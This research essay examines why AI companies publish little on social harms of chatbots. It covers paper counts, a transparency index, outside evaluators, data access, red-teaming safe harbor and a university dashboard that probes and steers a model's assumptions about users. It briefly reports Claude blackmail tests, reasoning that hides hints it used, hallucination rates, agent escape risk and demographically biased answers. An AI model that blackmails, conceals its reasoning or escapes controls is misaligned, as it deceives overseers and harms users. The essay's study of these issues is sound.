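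Commercial motives are a weaker explanation for research on sycophancy. A company that sells chatbots gains little by showing that people like being flattered. Yet Anthropic published some of the best-known early work on the subject, including evidence that people, and the models that stand in for human judges during training, sometimes prefer a persuasive, flattering answer to a correct one.

Strauss and colleagues blame beliefs as well as money. They argue that people who fear a catastrophe from very capable AI tend to see the model itself as the danger, and so pay less attention to the product around it or to how people use it. Reducing large-scale risks was an important founding aim of all three companies that Delaney and colleagues examined. An AI system might need to persuade people in order to escape human control, but it wouldn't need to get them addicted. Fear of catastrophe could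 therefore help explain why company researchers tested how persuasive a model was but wrote nothing about addiction to chatbots.

But research directly about catastrophe is rare too. Silva and Oduro found that only 28 of 2,182 safety papers were about scheming by AI systems, biological risks, tests for dangerous abilities, or ways of controlling a model that can't be trusted. Delaney and colleagues found three company papers on models that seek power and none on controlling untrusted models. Fear of catastrophe may still lead people into interpretability or alignment research, but it's hard to tell from abstracts why someone chose a subject.

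Hiring could produce the same gap without any manager discouraging research on bias, because a company that recruits mostly safety researchers will tend to get safety papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers into safety and ethics by their keywords and found that 83% of the links between co-authors joined people in the same group.

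But the two camps overlap more than that number suggests. Among researchers with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields. And a company that wanted more research on bias could hire people to do it, so whom it hires may reflect what it wants to know.

Universities have practical advantages in studying some topics. Many have medical schools, which probably explains part of the gap in medical papers, especially since "hospital" and "clinician" were among the search terms. They also have ethics boards to approve studies of people. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) thought the lack of formal ethics review in companies and non-profits made it harder to involve people in research, particularly risky research.

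University researchers do most of the published research on how companies try to develop AI responsibly. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviewed 161 empirical papers and found that 87% had academic authors, while about 20% had authors from industry. Most of these studies relied on talking to employees. Outsiders can get interviews more easily than permission to watch a team at work, but employees may describe their practices more favourably than an observer would.

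Companies are best equipped to lead research on how people use chatbots because they hold the usage data, yet they publish little of it. This gap is the best evidence in these counts for the influence of commercial incentives. Strauss and colleagues conclude that the organisations with the most data on harm have the least reason to study it publicly, and they want companies to give outside researchers access to the data.

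This may also explain why persuasion and sycophancy made up the same tiny share of papers in both groups. Companies had little reason to publish what their data showed, and academics, who were free to publish, had little data. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that researchers overlook addiction to AI and the loss of human skills, adds that companies' money and computing power have drawn academics towards the industry's topics. Its list of causes relies heavily on its authors' impressions, and they call for further work to test it.

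### Papers and effort

Perhaps companies do study these harms but don't publish the results. Delaney and colleagues suggest that a company might not publish safety research because it could help attackers or rivals, or because nobody wants to spend weeks turning an internal result into a paper. They expected research on resisting attacks to be especially likely to stay secret.

Google DeepMind published far fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, and Strauss and colleagues cite a Financial Times report that the company was holding back research to protect its lead. But secrecy probably doesn't fully explain the drop in the data, since the counts for Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also fell.

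Counting papers is a poor way to measure practical work on misinformation, because much of that work may never become research papers. In 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that someone had used Claude to manage a network of fake social media accounts for political influence. The employees who find and block such accounts may know more about the problem than most academics who write about it.

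Secrecy can also make a company look more interested in safety than it is. Suppose a company has 100 research projects, of which five are about safety. It publishes four of the five, because they are good for its reputation, but only 20 of the other 95, because the rest would help competitors. Safety then makes up 17% of its papers, the same share Strauss and colleagues found, but only 5% of its projects. If the company had 30 safety projects and kept 26 of them secret, it could publish the same 24 papers.

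In *how much of ai labs research is safety*, Finke used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers, and found that safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. One commenter pointed out that the count had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which contained more than a dozen relevant posts. Another argued that public data can't show how much of the companies' research is about safety, because the leading companies publish very little of the research that makes their main models more capable. Finke had already called the connection between the numbers and the companies' real priorities dubious.

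Staff numbers would be a better measure of effort, but companies rarely publish figures that outsiders can compare. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimated that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. This is a rough estimate from an opinion column, and it depends heavily on who is counted. The roughly 150 engineers whom Anthropic temporarily moved to security, reliability and privacy teams would equal a large share of that total.

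Counting papers also gives every result the same weight, whether it is minor or important, and whether others have confirmed it or nobody can repeat it. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, estimated that other researchers could reproduce 64% of the experimental papers from five leading AI conferences in 2024, up from 28% in 2014. They based this on whether papers came with code and data, and on success rates from an earlier study that tried to reproduce only 22 papers, so the true figure could be quite different. Even if only a quarter of papers are unreliable, a difference of a few papers between companies and universities on a topic such as persuasion means very little.

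None of these studies followed individual researchers, so they can't separate the effect of an employer from the kind of person it hires. Someone who joins Google to work on accuracy may never have wanted to study misinformation. A comparison of people who change jobs, like the one by Akcigit and colleagues, could show whether researchers who studied bias or misinformation dropped the subject after joining a company.

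## What companies disclose and what they let outsiders publish

A count of papers can't distinguish a company that never studied a harm from one that studied it and kept the results. Suppose that using a chatbot late at night makes teenagers sleep less. The public could fail to learn this for three different reasons:

- Nobody studies the question, because no manager or funder will pay for it.
- An analyst finds the effect in the company's usage data, but the company doesn't release the report.
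- A university sleep laboratory wants to investigate, but it has no records of when teenagers use the chatbot and no way to get them.

Better rewards for studying sleep could get the research started, but a company could still withhold the finished report or refuse to give the laboratory its records. Companies' rules on publication and access can therefore matter as much as their research budgets.

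### Unwelcome results

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy, according to four people familiar with the matter. They said this had contributed to at least two people leaving the economic research team, including the economist Tom Cunningham, who left in September. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, which summarises WIRED's story, Cunningham told colleagues in a parting message that the team was more or less working as OpenAI's advocacy arm. In WIRED's milder account, he saw a growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy.

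OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied in a message to staff that the company should talk about hard subjects but, as a leading developer, also had to work on solutions. A spokesperson told WIRED that OpenAI had broadened its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji.

Both accounts could be true, since a team can publish more papers overall but fewer about job losses. Under Chatterji, the team reported that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day, a figure OpenAI had good reason to publicise. But if 100 employees each save 50 minutes of an eight-hour day, their employer could get the same work from about 90 of them. OpenAI would have less reason to publicise a study of how many employers do that.

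Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, whom Gizmodo describes as an expert on damage control. An economist in that position has a reason to avoid awkward subjects even if nobody vetoes a paper. However, WIRED's sources were anonymous, and without seeing the unpublished drafts, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI held back good or weak research.

Heavy review can also stop papers without anyone intending to suppress them. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, complained that its publishing constraints had "become too much". He wrote that OpenAI had become so high-profile, and its work so scrutinized from different angles, that it was hard to publish on every topic that mattered. Suppose that five teams (legal, press, security, policy and product) must each approve a paper, and that they decide independently. If each approves 90% of papers, 59% get through.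 If each approves 70% of papers on an awkward subject, only 17% of those get through.

Google DeepMind tightened its own review around the same time. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to convince more people before they could publish. Former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release ideas that competitors could use, or results that made its Gemini models look bad compared with rivals. A current employee said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT, for fear of seeming hostile. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws.

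A six-month publication delay does little damage to a paper on a new training method, because the method will probably still work. The delay harms an audit of a chatbot more, because the company may have replaced the model by then.

Companies do publish some unfavourable findings about their own models. Anthropic's study of blackmail by Claude is one example. In another, from spring 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints about the answers into test questions, then checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time. The result was awkward for Anthropic because customers might read the reasoning as an accurate account of how Claude reached its answer. The same spring, OpenAI disclosed in its launch report for o3 that the model invented answers to 33% of the questions in a test about people, twice the rate of the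 older o1.

These cases show that companies publish some bad results. In each case, engineers can hope to fix the problem in the next model and then announce the improvement. OpenAI can't fix job losses by retraining ChatGPT. If companies are more willing to publish problems they can fix, the published record will look frank about models but contain much less about their effects on society. This is a guess from a few examples, and company leaders differ in what they discuss publicly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned in public that AI could eliminate many office jobs.

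### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A company can publish many papers and still not say what data it trained a model on or how many people use the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each of which describes a piece of information and what would count as disclosing it. A company earns one point for each indicator it satisfies.

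In the 2025 edition, 34 of the indicators cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model. For one of these, the researchers ask a company to name its five main sources for each way it acquired data. The other indicators cover the model itself, its release, how people use it and the effects of that use. The researchers ask each company for a report, then score its answers and give it a chance to clarify them. Every indicator counts equally, whether it concerns a bug bounty or the main sources of training data, so two companies with the same total may disclose very different things.

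The average score rose sharply in 2024 and then fell almost all the way back.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Indicators | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Original 100 | Public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Original 100 | Companies' own reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 | Revised 100 | Reports from seven companies; researchers' searches for six |

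Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method that let companies include new information in the reports they wrote for the researchers. On average, they did so for 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the indicators changed, and six companies, including Anthropic, did not submit a report. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so a low score may partly reflect how little effort a company put into answering.

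The list of companies changed too. The 2025 edition was the first to include xAI, which scored 14. Leaving it out would raise the average by about two points, so newcomers explain some of the fall, but scores also fell among companies that appeared in both years. Amazon's fell by 2 points, Anthropic's by 5, Google's by 6, OpenAI's by 14, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. Because the questions differed, these figures don't measure exactly how much more secretive each company became. Specific disclosures are the clearest evidence. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

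Companies were most secretive about training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models, and how that use affects the economy. They were more open about tests of their models' abilities and risks, but often left out details that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers can't tell whether a high score comes from ability or from memorized answers.

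Outsiders have a harder time making up for undisclosed information about usage than about testing. A university group can run its own tests on a released chatbot, but it can't find out how many people ask that chatbot about chest pain, or what they do next.

Open-weight models only partly solve the problem. Among companies that let people download their main models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Researchers who download a model from one of those three can inspect every parameter but still not know what data the model was trained on.

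Five companies in the Index belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues infer that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. A bank can ask where a model's data came from and choose another supplier if the answer is poor, while someone using a free chatbot has much less bargaining power. IBM, which scored 95 points, disclosed nearly everything on the list and stayed in business, but it isn't competing to build the most capable model and so has fewer secrets that rivals would want.

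Researchers who study corporate secrecy can have ties to the companies they score. Kevin Klyman, a lead researcher on one such study, started a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. A colleague reviewed Klyman's contributions.

### Promises to outside evaluators

Companies can show selected outsiders what they won't show the public. An *outside evaluator* is a person or organization that tests a developer's models but isn't employed by it, though some work in its offices. In September 2026, after that summer's security incidents, Amodei said these evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

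In private, both companies wanted more control than that, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Two people familiar with the negotiations said the companies feared that evaluators working inside one company could carry its secrets to another. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

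Either measure would have a drawback. Staff may be less frank with an evaluator when a colleague is listening, and the ban would make it harder for the same people to compare companies, which is one of the most useful things an outsider can do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for instance, covered the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The companies' position seems to have shifted during the talks. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. It keeps the right to review and approve reports by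 new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, the non-profit that had investigated the summer's incidents, now had access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team had six members with company equipment and desks, and Anthropic could still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

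Three weeks later, METR published its first results under this arrangement, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The speed matters because very fast progress could leave too little time to make new models safe. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, but in some cases it struggled to describe what was missing without revealing the redacted information.

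Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." There is a safety argument for this as well as a commercial one. If the evidence explains how to speed up AI research, publishing it could cause the danger METR was trying to assess. But a company could use the same reasoning to withhold almost anything about its most valuable methods, and readers cannot check how often it applies.

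METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had been more critical in May, when it wrote that another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the sample size and to the wording and coarseness of the questions. METR's own earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

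That criticism is useful because readers can follow it and see, for example, why a conclusion based on too small a survey is shaky. They can't do the same with the November findings. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to put it together. A second opinion would therefore be especially valuable, but only someone else with access to the evidence could give one.

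Access also revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, compares the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said AI had produced a large speed-up, but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was about it.

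Secrecy was much less of a problem for METR's earlier report on four companies. According to the report, none of the companies redacted anything important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. This may be because of the subject. Every rival would like to know how quickly a company's AI improves its own research, but an account of how an agent might escape its controls reveals less about how to build a better agent. If so, a study of whether a chatbot keeps teenagers awake should cause few disputes over trade secrets.

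But the evaluators that companies have hired so far mostly study other things. METR focuses on the abilities and risks of AI agents, and SecureBio, which also works with Anthropic, focuses on biological threats. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reports that experts worry this could make the evaluators less independent. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about the science of evaluation. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

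Who pays the evaluators is another difficulty. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the consulting firm Accenture will be paid to place evaluators inside Anthropic by Anthropic itself, which thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also lists financial independence among the qualities an evaluator needs. Accenture is large enough to lose the fee without much harm, but it also has a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to business customers, so a damning report could put more than the evaluation contract at risk. METR relies on donations instead, and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

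### When a government blocks access

Outside testers can also lose access for reasons that have little to do with a company's incentives. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, which has usually tested leading models before release, twice lost access to new models. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. Then, on 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them.

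The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The precaution is reasonable for models good at finding security flaws, although Britain is a close ally and the companies were about to sell the models to the public anyway. A US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, Anthropic's earlier refusal may not have been entirely its own decision.

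The restriction was short-lived. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the administration had dropped its request, leaving American developers free to give the institute early access. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment.

During those weeks the institute still had its budget, staff and questions to investigate, but its access to new models depended on the cooperation of foreign companies. A request from those companies' government was enough to interrupt that access.

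### Access to usage data in tiers

Strauss and colleagues propose sharing usage data with outside researchers. The usual objection is privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and deleting their names doesn't make them anonymous, because a conversation that mentions a rare disease, a job and a small town may be enough to identify someone.

Tiered access is meant to meet this objection by matching the data to what each researcher needs. The lowest tier is a set of public statistics, such as the share of conversations about health. These pose little privacy risk but can't answer many questions. Imagine that 1,000 people each have 50 conversations with a chatbot, and 2% of the conversations are about loneliness. Those 1,000 conversations could come from everyone mentioning loneliness once, or from 20 people who talk about nothing else. A psychologist would worry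 much more about the second case, but the public figure would be 2% in both.

In a middle tier, approved researchers could analyse the records on a secure system and take away results only after someone has checked them for personal details. The US Census Bureau lets researchers work with confidential records this way, and Akcigit and colleagues did so to follow the earnings of AI researchers without publishing anyone's salary. The psychologist could then count how many people account for the conversations about loneliness without reading the conversations.

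The highest tier would contain full conversations, shared with the consent of the people who had them. Consent removes most of the privacy objection, but people who are ashamed of how they use a chatbot are less likely to volunteer. Researchers could use the middle tier to find out how much the volunteers differ from other users.

Companies could also object on security grounds, since each new copy of the data is another target for thieves. In 2026, attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a university department with no security staff might be less able to protect the data. This risk is a good reason to have researchers work with the data where it is already held, but a weaker reason to refuse them access.

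The European Union's Digital Services Act addresses several of these objections. Researchers can ask a national regulator for non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The regulator checks that the researchers are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. A platform worried about its security or trade secrets can ask for changes to the request, but it must propose another way to provide the data. The law was written with social media in mind, and a similar rule for chatbots would have to deal with private conversations, which are more sensitive than most public posts.

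This kind of access mainly helps with questions that outsiders want to study but can't. It could also prompt work on neglected questions, because many more people could look at the data, including some with interests that no company shares. It would not make a company publish its own reports, but outsiders could repeat the analysis and publish their results.

### Protection for good-faith testing

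Researchers can study some problems without private data, by using a chatbot and recording what it does. But companies' terms of service often forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, and a company can close the account of anyone who tries. In the winter of 2023–24, the image company Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen, who had shown that its model would reproduce scenes from films. Midjourney later tied with xAI for the lowest score in the Transparency Index.

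*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and follow rules for reporting flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. The second promise matters because a ban can end a study within minutes, before any lawyer gets involved.

The main objection is that criminals also try to get round safeguards, and companies can find it hard to tell them from researchers. A person asking a chatbot how to make a nerve agent might be testing it or might want the instructions. Companies could reduce this confusion by letting researchers register through a university or another trusted body before they begin. Registration would suit a professor better than an independent artist like Southen, so a fair system would also need a way to appeal against a ban.

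A paper that describes a working jailbreak can help people who want to misuse the model. Security researchers usually tell the company before publishing and give it a fixed period, often 90 days, to fix the flaw. This delay works well when a fix exists. If a study shows that a chatbot gives worse advice to people who write in broken English, there may be no quick fix, but criminals could do little with the result.

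Companies may also cite the privacy of other users when they restrict outside research. In 2021, Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that recorded the advertisements they saw for the study. Facebook said a privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required it to act. A senior official at the commission replied that the settlement did not bar exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Someone other than the company needs to judge privacy objections, because even a sincere one can be wrong.

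Companies give up little by offering legal protection, and it would help outsiders who have the skills and interest but fear a ban or a lawsuit. It would not give them usage data or unreleased models, and it would have no effect on reports that companies keep internal.

### A right to publish

Publication rights address the remaining problem, which is that some completed studies never reach the public. An outside evaluator's contract could state what the company may remove, such as the details of a training method or instructions that would help an attacker, and require it to leave the rest. It could also put a time limit on redactions. Information that would help a rival in November 2026 may be common knowledge two years later, and METR could then publish the evidence behind its conclusions.

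Companies reply that no list can anticipate every secret. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. When the two sides disagree, the company has the stronger position because it can refuse to invite the evaluator back. An arbiter with security clearance, perhaps from a government institute, could settle such disputes without revealing the secret to competitors.

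Extending the same right to a company's own staff would be harder. If OpenAI's economists could publish whatever they found, Cunningham might have had less reason to leave, but managers might also have approved fewer studies. Suppose a study costs $200,000 and has a 40% chance of finding a harm. If it does, fixing the harm early saves the company $1 million, while publicity costs it $3 million. A company that can keep the result private expects to gain $200,000 from the study (40% of $1 million, less the cost). One that must publish expects to lose $1 million, so if it were interested only in profit, it would not run the study.

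An evaluator's right to publish creates the same temptation if the company can decide whether the evaluation takes place. Public companies can't avoid an audit by declining to hire an auditor, and an opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that AI needs comparable institutions. It supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress that would license Independent Verification Organizations to check frontier developers' work. These organizations would be most useful if companies could neither turn them away nor choose what they examine. Otherwise, a company could let an evaluator publish all its findings about cyberattacks but prevent it from studying whether the chatbot keeps teenagers awake.

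## A university prototype that shows users what a chatbot assumes about them

Outsiders with no access to a company's records can still study an open-weight model. Researchers at Harvard used one to investigate behavior that one of them had noticed in ChatGPT, whose internals are closed. In 2023 Fernanda Viégas, a native Portuguese speaker, asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what she should wear to a fancy work event. According to Weaver, it recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and began addressing her as a woman.

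Someone chatting in English could easily miss this, because English rarely marks the gender of the person spoken to. Viégas and Wattenberg suggest that users can see a similar effect in English by telling the chatbot their name and asking it to write about them in the third person.

The switch has at least two possible explanations. "Dress" often appears near feminine forms in Portuguese text, so a model that had learned which words go together might change its grammar without representing the user at all. Alternatively, the model might keep a running estimate of the user's gender, which the word "dress" changed. Such an estimate could also affect other answers, including advice that has nothing to do with clothes. Viégas and Wattenberg call a chatbot's internal representation of the user its *user model*.

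*The System Model and the User Model* (May 2023), an essay that Viégas and Wattenberg later revised as *Dashboards for AI*, argues that a chatbot should show users a live display of its user model and its *system model*, a representation of the chatbot itself. The system model might indicate, for example, whether the chatbot was writing fiction or fact. The essay is openly speculative. It assumes that neural networks contain representations that people can interpret, and Viégas and Wattenberg acknowledged that some researchers see language models as haphazard collections of statistics.

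### Reading the user model

Yida Chen, Wu, Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues built TalkTuner, a prototype that shows users what a chatbot assumes about them, and described it in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). As a proof of concept, it shows that this can be done, but not that it would work at scale or in a product.

The team used LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight chatbot model from Meta. For every token in a conversation, each of the model's layers produces 5,120 numbers, called activations. The researchers wanted to know whether these numbers contained information about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

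The researchers needed conversations with users whose attributes they already knew. They couldn't find suitable real ones, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat generate 13,900 conversations. One instruction asked for a conversation with a male user that reflected the user's gender. To check the results, the researchers had GPT-4 guess the imaginary users' attributes. Its guesses matched the intended labels 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it couldn't judge education reliably. The team dropped a non-binary category because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

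At the end of each conversation, the researchers added the words "I think the gender of this user is" (or the age, and so on), as if the chatbot had begun a sentence. They recorded the activations at the last word and used them to train *linear probes*. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If x is the list of activations and θ is the list of weights, the probability that the user belongs to a particular group is

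p = σ(x · θ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the weights until the probe gives high probabilities for users in the group and low ones for everyone else.

Suppose there were three activations instead of 5,120, with values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, and the probe for "female" had weights of 2, −1 and 2. The weighted sum is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the dashboard would show "female" with 77% confidence.

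The team trained the probes on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest. At the best layer, accuracy ranged from 94% for gender to 98% for age. Accuracy generally rose in deeper layers, which suggests that the probes were detecting something the model had computed and not only the words in the conversation.

Asking the chatbot was much less informative. It declined to name the user's gender in 88% of the conversations, saying it could not make assumptions. In one conversation that the researchers examined layer by layer, the middle layers pointed to the correct gender and the last two overrode it. Meta's safety training seems to have taught the model not to state a guess, without removing the information behind it.

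The gender probe also worked fairly well on text by real people. The researchers gave the model five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users whose gender they knew from labels on the site. Without further training, the probe was right 85% of the time, averaged over men and women. They had no similar test for the other three attributes.

### Changing the answer

A probe might find information that a model never uses. To see whether the user model affected the chatbot's answers, the team altered the activations while it was writing. They replaced x with

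x + N·v

where v points in the same direction as a probe's weights but has a length of 1, and N sets the strength of the push.

In the small example, the weights have a length of 3 (the square root of 4 + 1 + 4), so v is roughly (0.67, −0.33, 0.67). With N = 1, the sum rises from 1.2 to 4.2 and the probability of "female" rises from 77% to almost 99%. With N = −1, the sum falls to −1.8 and the probability to 14%.

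In LLaMa2Chat, the team used a strength of 8 in ten of the layers and repeated the change for every token of the answer. To make this change, they trained a second set of probes on activations from the end of the user's last message. These probes were slightly less accurate than the first set at reading attributes but better at changing answers.

The researchers wrote 30 questions for each attribute and generated two answers to each question. For socioeconomic status, for example, they pushed the user model towards high status for one answer and low status for the other. They counted a success if GPT-4 could tell which answer was which, so guessing would succeed about half the time.

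| Attribute | Groups | Accuracy of reading probes | Accuracy when a user message asks the chatbot | Success in changing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Child, adolescent, adult, older adult | 98% | 48% | 100% |
| Gender | Female, male | 94% | 10% | 93% |
| Education | Some schooling, high school, college or more | 96% | 60% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | Lower, middle, upper | 97% | 41% | 97% |

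Some of the changes affected the content of the answers as well as their tone. Asked how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. With the user model set to low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights. With education set to "some schooling", it explained molecular biology with emojis and a story about a delivery boy, and wrongly described a protein as a copy of a cell.

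These success rates are weak evidence of how strongly the user model affects everyday answers. The team chose questions whose answers might well depend on the attribute, such as what to wear on a first date, and changed the activations by a large amount. The experiment shows that moving the activations along these directions can change an answer, but the effect may be much weaker in an ordinary conversation.

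### The user study

TalkTuner shows the four attributes beside the chat, each with a confidence percentage that changes as the conversation goes on. A user who thinks an attribute is wrong can click an arrow to correct it, and the chatbot then answers again.

The team recruited 19 people, 11 women and eight men, and paid them $30 each. All had used chatbots before, 17 were under 35, and 16 were students or researchers. Participants asked the chatbot for advice on an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. Each person did one task with an ordinary chatbot, one with the display, and one with the display and the controls, thinking aloud as they worked.

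Most participants liked the dashboard. On a seven-point scale, they rated their desire to see the user model at 6.1 on average and their desire to use the controls at 6.0. Several preferred clicking a control to typing their personal details in every request. Nearly half of the participants used the controls to find biased answers. One man who had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives got an eight-day itinerary after he set his socioeconomic status to low. The researchers had not expected this kind of bias. Three participants got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male, and one of them, a woman, said, "It made me sad".

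Five people were uncomfortable that the chatbot inferred their demographics at all, and seven worried about privacy. Some disliked seeing a wrong guess, and one pointed out that a poor person might not enjoy having to mark themselves as poor to correct the display. But the discomfort did not necessarily make people want to hide the dashboard. If the user model was always there, one woman said, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it".

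After six turns of conversation, the display was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. (The researchers did not ask participants about socioeconomic status.) Across all turns, it was right 70% of the time for men and 59% for women. The study was so small that a handful of badly misread participants could account for that gap.

The dashboard can also accurately show a model's mistaken assumption about a user. One man had not mentioned his gender, and the chatbot kept recommending dresses. The dashboard showed that the model had classified him as a woman. This counts as an error in the 78% figure, but it helped him understand the advice he was getting. He would have been happy with stereotypical suggestions for a man, so he might not have liked a chatbot that ignored gender either.

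A study of 19 people is better for discovering reactions than for measuring how common they are. If 10% of users would run into some problem, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 19 people will run into it. If only 1% would, the chance falls to 17%. Eleven of the 19 (58%) enjoyed the dashboard and wanted to use it again, but even if the participants had been a random sample of the public, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. They were far from a random sample, since most came from science or technology and about half had doctorates. The study therefore can't show how people with little schooling would feel about a chatbot that displayed its guess about their education. It also covered only a single session, and users may enjoy the dashboard less once it is no longer new.

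### Stereotypes in the data or in the model

The probes may have learned stereotypes from the invented conversations. If the women in GPT-3.5's conversations talk about clothes, a probe for "female" may detect talk about clothes rather than gender. At the 2025 workshop where Viégas and Wattenberg showed the prototype, some participants worried that probes reflect stereotypes more than insight, and one proposal was to use real conversations in future studies.

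In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) made a similar criticism and designed an experiment to avoid the problem. They wrote 14,000 conversations from templates, which let them control separately whether users stated their demographic group and whether users mentioned stereotypical foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. They trained their probes only on introductions, such as "Hello I am a 16-year-old", so the probes could not learn stereotypes such as teenagers liking the mall.

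The researchers still found stereotyping in all three open-weight models they tested. When users did not state their group, the models inferred it from stereotypical topics, especially for gender and race, and they sometimes did so even when users had said who they were. In one example, a Google model treated a user as a woman after he introduced himself as male and then talked about hobbies such as clothing design. Pushing the activations towards the stated identity largely corrected such mistakes.

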